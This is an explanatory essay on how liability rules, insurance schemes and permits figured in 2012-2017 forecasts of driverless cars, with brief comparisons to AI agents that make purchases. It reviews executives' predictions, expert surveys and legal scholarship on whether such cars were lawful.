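# Liability, insurance and permits in forecasts of driverless cars and AI agents

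## What has to happen before a machine may act on its own?

A driverless car is driven by a computer, with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or a firm, such as buying goods, writing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Either machine can be demonstrated long before its maker may offer it to the public, because laws, insurers, permit offices and organisations add delays, costs and limits, which together make up legal and institutional friction. Between 2012 and 2017, carmakers, technology companies, banks and expert panels published dates for the arrival of driverless cars, and most of those dates passed with few such cars on the road. Critics often blame forecasters for ignoring the law. Whether this criticism is fair, and whether it also applies to forecasts of AI agents, depends on what else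 a working machine needs before it may be offered to the public.

Take a car that crosses a city with an empty driver's seat while its engineers and a few journalists watch. It stops for a school bus, gets round a delivery van and parks. The company still cannot sell rides the next morning. It needs:

- evidence that the car manages the roads, weather and hours that the engineers did not pick for the demonstration;
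- permission to run the car without a driver, wherever the authorities demand it;
- somebody to answer for a crash, since there is no driver to blame;
- an insurer that will cover the car at a price the fares can bear;
- passengers who want the ride.

An office manager might ask a software agent to replace a broken printer. The agent would compare models, pay with the company card, file the invoice and email the staff. Its maker probably needs no permit to sell it, but the firm has to give it access to the card and the mailbox, and the shop and the bank have to accept an order that no person typed. Someone has to settle who pays if the agent orders forty printers instead of one, and the firm's insurer may want to know too. The agent also has to handle hundreds of routine orders involving discontinued models and misleading listings. A household agent would notice a cancelled train, book another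 seat and message the friend waiting at the other end. A chatbot that only suggests a train is not an agent in this sense, because the person still does the booking.

### The driving levels

The legal requirements for a car depend on how much of the driving a person still does. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued the usual scale for measuring this in 2014. The current text is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and a one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), adds example features.

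| Level | Name | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives | Blind-spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with help on steering or on speed | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial | Supervises all the time | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | Conditional | May look away, but must take over when asked | Traffic-jam chauffeur |
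| 4 | High | Rides, within set limits | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full | Rides, anywhere and in all conditions | None on sale |

The important boundary lies between Level 2 and Level 3, and an onlooker can easily miss it. In the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026), a reporter for the German news agency dpa described a test drive on a motorway near Stuttgart. A Mercedes repeatedly accelerated to 130 km/h, signalled, overtook and pulled back in while the driver's hands lay idle. This was Level 2 automation, so the driver had to stay alert and ready to intervene throughout and, in SAE's terms, was driving the whole time.

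The SAE level describes who has which job and gives little information about how well the machine does its own. SAE International assigns the jobs according to how the feature is designed, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, and is neglecting that role. The level applies to the feature in use at that moment, so one car can pass through several levels in one trip.

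A system can therefore drive skillfully and still be classed at a low level of automation. Some Tesla owners use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but the system remains at Level 2, and the person at the wheel is responsible for all of the driving. To reach a higher level, Tesla would have to stop relying on that person. Christoph Stiller, who studies self-driving technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told dpa that cameras alone could in theory do the driving, but do not yet provide the safety a maker needs in order to take on the responsibility.

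Carmakers have sold very few Level 3 systems. From March 2024, BMW charged an extra €6,000 for one that let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving* (2026). Mercedes-Benz had a similar system, the first of its kind in the United States, but has shelved it, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (2026). Level 4 exists mainly as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel and are run by companies such as Waymo, a sister firm of Google.

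### Who pays for a crash

Suppose a car is moving slowly along a motorway with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature switched on. The feature signals the driver to take over. The driver, who is watching a film, reacts late, and the car hits the back of a van, injuring its driver. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and in this crash it could fall on three parties.

The driver might be liable for negligence, the usual basis for claims after road accidents. The injured person has to show that the driver owed a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, that this failure caused the harm, that this kind of harm was foreseeable, and that there was real damage. Missing a clear request to take over looks like a failure of care, but much less so if the request came one second before the impact, since a careful person would also have been too late.

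In that event the carmaker may face a claim under product liability, the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a teaching text for American law students, explains that somebody who sells a used car to a neighbour is liable only for negligence, while somebody in the business of selling cars is judged by whether the car was defective. A manufacturing defect, such as one radar unit fitted crookedly at the factory, counts even if the maker took all possible care. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative, such as a longer warning before handover, would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Instructions can also be defective, for example if the handbook left out that low sun blinds the camera. Design claims are difficult for driving software, because the van's driver would need experts to show that a better design was available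 and would have prevented this crash. If a product hurts somebody while working exactly as it should, product liability gives the victim nothing.

A court may well blame both the driver and the maker, but the van's driver has hospital bills to pay in the meantime. Every American state except New Hampshire requires drivers to carry liability insurance, as does the District of Columbia, according to *Uninsured Motorists* (2023), a page from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. This lets a victim collect even from a driver with no savings. But a liability insurer pays because its customer is liable. If the fault lay in the car, the insurer can dispute the claim, and the victim has to sue the manufacturer, which costs far more than an ordinary road claim. *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2018)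 summarises a workshop of insurers, lawyers, carmakers and regulators. Among its conclusions were that manufacturers with powerful brands will hesitate to admit fault and that insurers need data from the cars before they can price the risk at all.

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, as it stood in April 2024, makes the insurer directly liable when an insured car on an official list causes an accident while driving itself, so the van's driver would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that anything was defective. Once the amount is settled, the insurer can claim from whoever else is liable, which may be the carmaker. The person in the automated car can also claim from the insurer, unless the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

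Insurers can do little to avoid this through exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from what a policy covers. They may exclude an insured person's own losses if that person made prohibited changes to the software or skipped an update they should have known was safety-critical. Even then, they must pay an injured stranger first and recover the money from the policyholder afterwards. The scheme applies only when a car is "driving itself", meaning that it is in a mode where no individual controls it or needs to monitor it. The Mercedes on the motorway near Stuttgart would not qualify, so the ordinary rules of negligence would apply to its driver.

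### Permission before, liability after

Negligence and product liability apply once somebody is hurt, whether or not an official has approved the car or the driver. Prior permission instead forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Most countries use both for human drivers, who need a licence before they start and pay for the harm they do afterwards. The British scheme for automated cars also combines them, since the insurer pays after a crash only if a minister has already listed the car as able to drive itself safely and lawfully in at least some circumstances.

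In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that affect the choice between liability and safety regulation.

1. Who knows more about the risk. A company with years of driving logs probably knows more than a permit office, which is a reason to let the company judge and make it pay for its mistakes.
2. Whether the party at fault could pay in full. A start-up whose agent has access to thousands of bank accounts can lose no more than the start-up owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops working on it well before the harm stops growing.
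3. Whether anybody would sue. A crash leaves a victim and a wreck. An agent that overpays by a few pence on each of a million orders leaves hardly anyone with a reason to go to court.
4. Administrative cost. A permit office has to examine every applicant, while courts see only the cases where something went wrong.

In the 1983 working paper of the same title, Shavell argued that societies' choices look broadly sensible on these grounds. Liability suits typical accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) adds that neither liability nor regulation is adequate alone. Regulators do not know enough about the risk, and liability weakens when injurers escape suit or cannot pay, so using both is generally better.

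Shavell asked which arrangement serves society, while a forecaster asks when customers will get the product. Prior permission delays the product until an official signs an approval, which happens on a specific date. Liability adds a cost of unknown size rather than a required wait, so a company may launch anyway, launch in one easy city, or hold off rather than risk the first big verdict. This makes liability's effect much harder to see in the record, because a company that holds back for fear of lawsuits seldom leaves a dated document.

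### Regulatory delay and regulatory lag

*Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), Gwern Branwen's notes on how fast Western legislators respond to new technology, distinguishes regulatory delay from regulatory lag. Delay is the time between a technology becoming workable and the law permitting it. Lag is the time between people being able to use a technology and the law responding to it. Branwen thought that software, and artificial intelligence in particular, is mostly unregulated and so faces lag rather than delay.

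High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, is an example of law lagging behind technology. According to Branwen, it became possible in 1998 and grew dramatically from 2005, but by mid-2013 the United States had passed no legislation on it. Branwen put the lag at more than five years, compared with more than six for self-driving cars and about thirty for computer hacking. These are one person's rough estimates from three examples, and Branwen noted that few researchers had tried to measure such lags. The estimates also depend on what counts as a response, since a regulator can act long before legislation is passed. After share prices plunged within the day in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules for halting trade in individual shares on 10 June, only five weeks later. It could move quickly because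 it already had the power to act and the crash had been frightening. Branwen thought the early rule changes did little, which may be fair.

Self-driving cars fit the scheme less neatly than Branwen's list suggests. The six years run from 2005, when several vehicles finished a driverless desert race organised by the American military's research agency, to Nevada's law of 2011. Whether to call that lag or delay depends on whether the older traffic code required a human driver. If it did, the cars were waiting for permission; otherwise, they could already drive. The notes include a 2012 newspaper report that most states neither prohibited nor permitted such cars, and lawyers can interpret that as either allowing or forbidding them.

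The same doubt applies to AI agents. The maker of the printer-buying agent can release it today and the rules can come later, which is lag. An agent that gives medical advice or moves clients' money does work for which people already need licences, so it may face delay. Governments have also written rules for AI since 2013, so Branwen's "mostly unregulated" is a starting point for AI agents but no longer describes them.

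### Capability and deployment

A forecast of capability gives a date by which a system will be able to do a task, and a test can show whether it came true. Deployment is use by ordinary customers under normal conditions. A forecast of deployment therefore depends on everything on the two lists at the start, and it can fail even if the engineers deliver on time.

A rollout can also fail for reasons unrelated to law. BMW's Level 3 system worked, was legal to use and was on sale, but BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, heise reported. The system takes over only below 60 km/h on a motorway, so it is useful mainly in traffic jams. Caution about liability may have contributed to the 60 km/h cap, but heise's report does not show that, and it would be a mistake to blame legal obstacles for every slow rollout.

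NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, tells the public that Level 4 technology is not available on today's vehicles for consumer purchase, but people do ride in Waymo's robotaxis. Whether a forecast that Level 4 cars would be "available" by now was correct therefore depends on whether it meant cars people can ride in or cars they can buy. NHTSA also lists liability and insurance among the questions that policymakers are working on before automated driving systems reach the public.

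For a car with an empty driver's seat, the date the technology is capable enough is roughly the earliest possible deployment date, and permits, insurance and customers can only push deployment later. Supervised products can be sold sooner, before the machine can be trusted alone, because a person stays responsible for it. Tesla can sell software that handles most of a trip because the owner does the rest of the driving and remains legally responsible. An AI company can likewise sell an agent that fills a shopping basket and waits for a person to press "buy". A forecaster who counts such products will report an early success, while one who is waiting for a machine that operates without a person may see a missed date in the same market.

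## What did the forecasts of 2012 to 2017 assume about the law?

Forecasters treated the law in four ways. Some named a date and either left out liability and permits or assumed both were being dealt with. Some said the cars were nearly ready and only legislation stood in the way. Others estimated when the technology would be ready and added a fixed number of years for regulators. A few, mostly researchers, considered both favorable and unfavorable legal outcomes and varied their estimates accordingly. The table sorts the better-known forecasts this way, although Brin's does not fit neatly into any row.

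| Treatment of the law | Who and when | Prediction | On liability or permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving cars, October 2015 | A car to buy in about four years | No mention |
| In hand | Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, September 2012 | "Ordinary people" within five years | Expected heavy scrutiny first |
| The only barrier left | Carlos Ghosn, head of Renault-Nissan, June 2014 | First cars in 2018, Europe in 2020 | Legislation and responsibility are the problem |
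| A fixed wait | Elon Musk, head of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | One more year for regulators, five or more in some places |
| A fixed wait | Adam Jonas, Morgan Stanley analyst, February 2014 | Driverless cars from 2026 | Liability problems over by then |
| An unknown | Victoria Transport Policy Institute, December 2013 | Most benefits in the 2040s to 2060s | Some benefits may need a ban on human drivers |
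| An unknown | Twenty experts on a University of Michigan panel, 2014 | Full automation in 2030 | A separate range of dates for each legal step |
| An unknown | Twenty experts in the Netherlands, 2017 | 7% to 61% of cars fully automated by 2050 | The share depends on policy |

### Brin, Urmson and dates without conditions

California's governor, Jerry Brown, signed the state's driverless-car law at Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, and Sergey Brin took questions there. The fullest record is an IDG news story, *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself* (2012). Brin expected more Google employees to start testing the cars within a year and hoped for broader use "within several years after that". He said he was reluctant to "overpromise", but added that you could "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this".

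Brin probably had the law in mind when he made his five-year forecast, since he made it at the signing of California's driverless car bill. Google had pushed for the bill, according to The Day's *Google's Brin joins California Gov. Jerry Brown at driverless car law signing* (2012), and press accounts quoted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars* describe the company giving state lawmakers rides in its cars. Under the law, the Department of Motor Vehicles would have to approve the car, and the person behind the wheel would need a separate permit. The department had until 1 January 2015 to write the rules, as Chea reported in *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* for the Associated Press, so nearly half of Brin's five years could pass before the rules existed.

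Carmakers worried about liability more than Google did. Their trade group, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, complained that the law did nothing to protect a carmaker if someone else converted its car to drive itself. Brin and Brown rode to the ceremony in such a conversion, a Toyota Prius fitted with Google's equipment. Google had no plans to build its own cars, so another company would mostly have had to deal with any claim against the original maker.

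Brin spent more of the press conference on safety. The cars had gone at most about 50,000 miles without a driver having to step in for safety, and he called that not good enough. In July 2014 he still called the project a big bet with "many technical and policy risks", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Chief Sees End to Individual Car Ownership* (2014).

Urmson, who ran the project, tied its timeline to his son's driving age. At a TED conference in 2015, he said that his son was 11 and due to take his driving test in "four and a half years", and that the team was committed to making sure that didn't happen, MyJoyOnline reported. *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think* (Levin, 2015) reports that when journalists asked that October when they could buy such a car, Urmson again mentioned his son, now 12, and gave a horizon of about four years. Both remarks imply a date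 around late 2019. Neither mentions a permit, but both are closer to goals than to forecasts.

Urmson had been more careful in January 2015. According to Claims Journal's *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years* (2015), he told reporters in Detroit that the public would be using the cars on public roads in two to five years, but as test vehicles. He refused to say when driverless cars would be in widespread use because the system first had to be safe enough, an engineering condition. In June 2019, the year his son was due to reach driving age, Urmson was running a different company, Aurora. He told Slate, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, that he now expected robot cars in a handful of American cities in five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50.

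Carmakers' public forecasts mostly gave a year and a product. Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2019) collected several of them in *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* and warned that carmakers have an interest in sounding confident. Nissan announced in August 2013 that it would have fully automated vehicles in 2020, and in November 2017 it moved the date to 2022. BMW said in July 2016 that its first fully automated cars would be in production by 2021, but the model it later presented for that year had a steering wheel that "retracts slightly". Ford promised fully automated cars for commercial ride sharing in 2021, but its chief technical officer doubted that customers would get a car without a steering wheel or pedals before 2025.

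Insurance Journal's *Calif. Governor Green Lights Driverless Cars* (2012) reported a forecast by the consulting firm KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research, a Michigan institute, that the first self-driving cars would reach showrooms in 2019. The article attached no legal condition to the date. KPMG's report may well have included one, since news stories tend to keep a forecast's year and drop its conditions.

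### Scoring Brin

Reporters turned Brin's answers into several different forecasts. The Los Angeles Times' *Brown signs bill regulating self-driving cars in California* reported him as saying that the cars could be functional and safe on public streets within a handful of years. CNN, in a story reprinted in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Now Legal In California*, reported that he hoped they could drive on public streets in five years or less. The cars had already covered some 300,000 miles with a person on board. eTeknix's headline, *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*, went furthest, and nothing Brin said supports it. The other statement that people remember, that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade, is Chea's paraphrase, not a quotation.

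Brin's deadlines are therefore September 2017 for "ordinary people" and September 2022 for commercial sale. Whether he met them depends on what he promised.

| Possible meaning | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people ride in a car that drives itself, with a test driver at the wheel | 2017 | Right. Waymo opened such rides to selected Phoenix residents that April |
| Ordinary people ride with the driver's seat empty | 2017 | Wrong. Waymo opened such a service to the general public in October 2020 |
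| Ordinary people own a car that needs no driver | 2017 | Wrong |
| A company sells rides in driverless cars | 2022 | Right, in Phoenix and a few other cities |
| A company sells cars that need no driver | 2022 | Wrong, and still wrong in 2026 |

Read literally, "this" in the first promise meant the technology Brin had just ridden in, with Urmson in the driver's seat of the Prius throughout. On that reading, which is also the most charitable, the promise came true about five months before its deadline. But Brin also talked that day about cars that would drop their owners at the office and drive off to park themselves, and hardly anyone listening would have pictured an engineer at the wheel. Around 2017 the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that no completely self-driving vehicle was on sale and that a fully autonomous transport system was decades away at best.

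Chea's paraphrase doesn't specify whether "available" means cars to ride in or cars to buy. Gardner Web's *Google Focusing Self-Driving Tech on Shared-Ride Cars* says Brin later told reporters that the first use would be taxi-like services rather than private cars, because Google wanted as many people as possible to experience the technology quickly.

### Ghosn and the last barrier

In June 2014, Renault-Nissan CEO Carlos Ghosn told the French Automobile Club, "The problem isn't technology, it's legislation, and the whole question of responsibility" (Reuters, published in The Irish Times as *Self-driving cars may hit roads in 2018, says Renault-Nissan CEO*). People who repeat the line usually leave out the last part, about who is responsible once there is nobody in the car. Ghosn expected the first cars in France, Japan and the United States in 2018, with sales starting across Europe in 2020,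 provided red tape did not get in the way.

Ghosn's open question about responsibility concerned an empty car, but Renault's prototype still needed somebody behind the wheel. It was a version of the small electric Zoe that let drivers release the controls below 30 km/h. Lawmakers were already dealing with cars like that. Germany, Italy and France had pushed for a change to the United Nations rules that would let a car drive itself as long as a driver was present and able to take over. An empty car is far harder to build than a traffic-jam assistant. So Ghosn may have been right that legislation was the main thing holding back the Zoe, but that says very little about whether anyone could build an empty car.

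Google's engineers, who were building that car, still had much technical work to do two years later. Dmitri Dolgov told Fortune (2016) that the team had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had since spent most of its time on the last 10%, such as construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles. The magazine reported that Google hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020 and listed complex, changing regulations among the obstacles it would have to overcome by then.

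### A date plus a wait

In December 2015, Musk forecast the technology and its legal approval separately. "I think we have all the pieces", he said in an interview for *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015). He expected complete autonomy, meaning a car less likely to crash than a person, in about two years. He thought regulators would then need about another year to satisfy themselves that it was safe and go through an approval process, and that some jurisdictions might take five years or more. On that schedule, the first approvals would come near the end of 2018.

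Musk thought regulators would be comfortable once statistics showed that the software was safer. Tesla would gather them by running the software in "shadow mode", recording what it would have done while a person drove. California had just published draft rules that barred fully driverless cars without a steering wheel or a brake pedal. Google called the rules a ceiling on the technology's potential, but Musk agreed with the ban for the time being because the data did not exist yet. On his account, the legal wait depends on evidence, so a company can shorten it by driving more miles.

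Musk's estimate for the technology was much less steady than his estimate for regulation. Fifteen months earlier, he had said the technology would take five or six years. The new estimate moved the date two to three years earlier, a change larger than the one year he allowed for regulators. The software Tesla owners use still needs a supervising driver, so the forecast was wrong about the technology before the year for regulators could begin.

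Morgan Stanley's analysts based their 2013 report mainly on brainstorming sessions with car executives, according to Gardner Web's *Forecast*. They thought virtually all the necessary technologies existed and predicted that fully autonomous cars would reach the market between 2018 and 2022. They expected it to take roughly 20 more years to replace the rest of the world's fleet. According to *Morgan Stanley predicts autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020*, they saw infrastructure, liability after an accident and customer acceptance as the main obstacles.

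In February 2014 Jonas, Morgan Stanley's car analyst, circulated a chart that showed autonomous cars overcoming their liability and infrastructure problems in 2026, HuffPost reported. Until then, on the chart, the cars could drive themselves but the driver had to stay attentive. The chart labelled the next stage "100% autonomous, utopian society", and Gizmodo's *Morgan Stanley Thinks Self-Driving Cars Will Bring Utopia by 2026* suggested the label might be a joke that somebody had forgotten to edit out.

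Together, the two timelines leave four to eight years between a capable car and a car nobody has to watch. That gap can only be an upper limit on the bank's estimate of legal delay, because infrastructure accounts for part of it and the two documents may not mean the same thing by "autonomous". Neither document explains how courts or insurers would settle liability by 2026 in particular.

2026 was a decent guess for driverless rides in cities, but a poor one for the start of complete autonomy in private cars. Morgan Stanley's *Driverless Cars Take the Fast Lane* (2026) estimated in January that driverless cars were within reach of 15% of the American urban population and forecast that the share would pass 30% during the year.

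RethinkX, a think tank, counted the years in its 2017 forecast from the day regulators approve driverless cars. It did not predict when that would happen, so slow legislation could not make the forecast wrong. The forecast is also hard to check, because American states pass their own laws and there is no single day of approval to count from.

### Forecasts that let the law vary

In a Dutch study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe, Milakis and colleagues asked 20 experts to build scenarios for the Netherlands. The experts put the fully automated share of the fleet in 2050 between 7% and 61%, depending on how restrictive or progressive they assumed transport policy would be. Such a wide range is not much use to a carmaker choosing a launch year, but it shows the law's influence better than a single date would have, because readers can see that the policy assumption changes the answer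 several-fold.

Most forecasters considered when a state would allow driverless cars on the road, but hardly any considered when it would ban human drivers. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research body run by Todd Litman, did consider a ban. In a December 2013 report quoted by HuffPost, it expected affluent people who do not drive to benefit first, in the 2020s or 2030s. Less congestion, fewer crashes and cheap transport for people on low incomes would come only when the cars were common and affordable, probably in the 2040s to 2060s. Some of the benefits might require governments to prohibit human drivers on certain roads, which could take longer still.

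Consultants noticed the uncertainty too. *Revolution Versus Regulation*, a Boston Consulting Group report by Lang, Rüßmann and colleagues, presented its subject as a set of make-or-break questions.

Steven Underwood, an engineer at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus, made the most detailed forecast of when the law would change in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's anonymous answers and answer again. Twenty specialists in robotics, cars and transport engineering completed three rounds over a year. They forecast dates for the cars and for seven policy steps. All seven steps concern cars that drive themselves for the whole trip, which an older American scale called Level 4.

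| Policy step | Median year | Middle half of answers | Experts who said "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state sets comprehensive insurance rules on who is liable | 2018 | 2017–2020 | 0 |
| Federal standards for testing and compliance | 2018 | 2018–2025 | 0 |
| Enough states legalise the cars for a cross-country trip | 2020 | 2018–2025 | 2 |
| Federal rules on consumer protection and vehicle data | 2022 | 2019–2025 | 0 |
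| A carmaker sells such cars fully insured | 2025 | 2023–2030 | 3 |
| First state reserves a motorway lane for them | 2025 | 2020–2030 | 4 |
| First state lets people ride without anyone in the driver's seat | 2030 | 2025–2035 | 0 |

The experts agreed fairly closely that the first state would settle liability within about four years. They were far less sure about federal standards, where the middle half of the answers spans seven years. Waymo's passengers already ride with nobody at the wheel, so in some places permission came well before the year the panel thought most likely, shown in the last row.

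Underwood then wrote a single "most-likely" scenario, as many forecasters do once they have a good set of ranges. He reasoned that the dates for the first decade varied only modestly. In this scenario, NHTSA approves a testing protocol between 2020 and 2025, and no-fault insurance designed for highly automated cars arrives at the same time as the cars. The seven-year range for federal standards has no visible effect on the scenario.

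### What the surveys measured

Surveys from 2014 are the main evidence that the profession took the law seriously. Their results depend on which experts were asked, though people often cite them as proof that experts thought liability was the hardest problem. Underwood asked his panel to rank seven barriers to fielding Level 5 cars. Technology had the highest mean score (4.88), followed by legal liability (4.33), regulations (4.27), cost (3.47), roads and infrastructure (3.08), consumer acceptance (2.47) and social acceptance (2.33).

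The panel of twenty ranked technology as the hardest barrier. His text calls 1 the most difficult rank, which would reverse this result. But he lists the barriers from the highest score to the lowest and describes liability as coming "to the top" in a later survey where it scored highest, so a higher score must mean a harder barrier.

Underwood asked the same question at two conferences, and liability ranked first at both. At the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco in July 2014, liability scored 5.16, regulations 4.43, cost 4.36 and technology 4.26, according to the slides in *Future of Automated Vehicles* (Underwood, 2015). At an SAE conference in Detroit that October, liability scored 5.84, a full point above the next barrier, and technology came last. The slides list 250 respondents in San Francisco and 151 in Detroit, while the report lists 217 or 228 for San Francisco, depending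 on the page, and 157 for Detroit.

Most of the Detroit respondents (85%) had a background in electrical or mechanical engineering, so it is a little surprising that they considered the engineering easier than the other obstacles. Underwood speculates that the ranking reflects how much the respondents knew about automated driving, with the specialists on the panel more aware of what was still missing. People may also tend to rank highest the obstacles they can't control.

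The three groups disagreed about the hardest barrier and still gave the same median year, 2030, for full automation. If respondents had derived their dates from the barriers, those who named unsettled liability as the main barrier should have given at least slightly different dates from those who named unfinished software. However, Underwood had shown the conference attendees his panel's median dates before they answered, so the later surveys were not independent of the first. The Delphi method also moves respondents towards agreement. Across all levels of automation, the number of "never" answers on the panel fell from nine in the first round to one in the third. Underwood interprets this as growing confidence in the technology, the public and the institutions, but some of the drop may be due to the experts moving towards one another's views.

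IEEE (2014), the professional body for electrical engineers, surveyed more than 200 people, some at a vehicle symposium in Dearborn and others through a mailing list. They ranged from university students to people with over 20 years in the field. They ranked legal liability, policymakers and consumer acceptance as bigger obstacles to mass adoption of driverless cars than cost, infrastructure and technology. Over 75% expected all 50 states to permit driverless cars by 2035.

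Yaobin Chen, an engineering professor at Purdue, said in the press release that once liability and policy were in place, "the technology and infrastructure will be there". Ghosn held the same position, but Chen, as an academic, wasn't selling cars. IEEE also found the same opinions at every level of experience. This counts against Underwood's idea that knowledge explains the difference, though years in a field are not the same as knowledge of this particular problem.

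Both surveys are limited as evidence about legal delay. Ranking the barriers doesn't show how long each will last, so liability could be the hardest barrier and still be resolved in two years. Underwood asked about Level 5 and IEEE about mass adoption, and neither question covers a robotaxi company that wants to start service in one city.

The public's forecasts left out the law because the survey question didn't mention it. Between June 2014 and January 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran 15 online surveys through a crowdsourcing service and collected usable answers from 18,970 people in 128 countries. They asked in which year "most cars will be able to drive fully automatically" in the respondent's country. The median answer was 2030, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2025 to 2050. "Able to" refers to capability, so a respondent who thought the cars would be ready in 2030 but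 illegal until 2040 should have answered 2030. But "most cars" refers to the whole fleet, which takes decades to replace, so the answers probably mix predictions about capability with predictions about fleet replacement.

People became more cautious as 2020 approached. In the surveys of 2014 to 2016, 15% to 22% of respondents named 2020, compared with 3% to 5% in 2018. Among those who took part more than once, 39.4% moved their date later and 35.3% moved it earlier, a small net shift toward later dates. A separate group of 38 students and staff at a Dutch technical university gave a median date of 2040.

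Professionals elsewhere were more pessimistic than IEEE's respondents. In a 2014 London survey that the same authors cite, Begg asked 3,500 transport professionals when Level 4 cars would be commonplace on British roads. Only 10% said 2030, and 30% said never. The American researcher Steven Shladover said in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. Investors were more optimistic. At a Morgan Stanley conference in 2017, two thirds of respondents expected Level 5 cars to cover most of the world's miles by 2035, according to Autocar Pro's *Morgan Stanley reveals 'Future of Transportation' survey results* (2017).

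### Did forecasters assume the law away?

Most of the forecasters did consider the law. Brin, Ghosn, Musk and Jonas all mentioned it, and in 2014 hundreds of engineers ranked it as a bigger obstacle than the technology. Urmson's silence on the subject in October 2015 is weak evidence that he ignored it, since by December his employer was publicly attacking California's draft rules.

The stronger criticism of these forecasts is about how they used the law. Musk allowed for slow jurisdictions, and none of the other executives went much further. Ghosn's date depended on red tape not getting in the way, so he could always blame legislators if he missed it. Jonas named a year in which liability issues would be settled. Underwood's panel did give proper ranges for the legal steps, but the scenario written for policymakers left them out.

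Blaming the law also made it easier to overestimate the cars, because if liability was the last barrier, the technology had to be nearly finished. Ghosn, Morgan Stanley's analysts and most of the IEEE sample believed something close to that, and Musk was only a little more cautious. When Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, admitted in 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", he did not mention legislators. The people who ranked technology as the hardest barrier in 2014 were the twenty on Underwood's panel, and even they expected a car that could drive anywhere by 2030.

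## What did lawyers expect of driverless cars?

When Ghosn blamed legislation and "responsibility" in 2014, lawyers had been arguing about both for several years. They disagreed about whether a driverless car needed a new law before it could use the road, and whether carmakers would be willing to sell one if they had to pay for its crashes.

### Were the cars illegal?

In a 2011 New York Times column, which *Notes on Autonomous Cars* reproduces at length, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "The driverless car is illegal in all 50 states." Google was then lobbying Nevada to let it test its cars, and Cowen took the need for lobbying as a sign of ambivalence toward change. State, local and federal laws presumed a human driver, and no state had a working system for inspecting a car's computer as it inspects brake lights. Cowen wanted faster safety trials and a promise to cap liability for cars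 that passed. In a blog post about the column, *In praise of driverless cars, don’t regulate them into oblivion* (Marginal Revolution, 2011), Cowen added that its real subject was the hidden cost of regulation, which builds up like pebbles in a stream until the water stops, even though no single pebble blocks it.

Ryan Calo, who directed work on privacy and robotics at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, agreed that the law might delay driverless cars. But in *On The Legality Of Driverless Vehicles*, Calo (2011) doubted that Cowen had surveyed fifty states. Cowen's one example was an ordinance in Falls Church, Virginia, that forbids operating a vehicle without giving it "full time and attention". Calo replied that nobody operates a driverless car, so on one reading a passenger cannot break the rule. Cowen had also asked whether the police would pull over a car whose only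 occupant was singing shirtless in the back seat. Calo said they might, but that police sometimes stop people who have done nothing illegal, and courts exist partly to correct that. Calo worried that telling inventors their product was illegal could discourage them almost as much as a ban.

Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford Law School, did the survey, released it as a working paper in 2012, and updated it as a law review article, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014). Smith started from the principle that people may do whatever no law prohibits, then looked for a prohibition in three places.

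The most awkward law was a treaty, the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it. Because a treaty ranks as federal law, no state can repeal it. Smith thought a person who can start the car, stop it and take over at any point meets the driver requirement. In a summary of the study, Smith (2013) argued that a car with nobody at the wheel would also essentially be under control if it drove at least as safely and lawfully as a person, whether its legal driver was a human, a computer or a company. That is a bigger step, because the convention defines a driver as a "person", as Stanford CIS (2012) explained in an earlier post. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), Smith still called the relationship between this requirement and automated cars uncertain.

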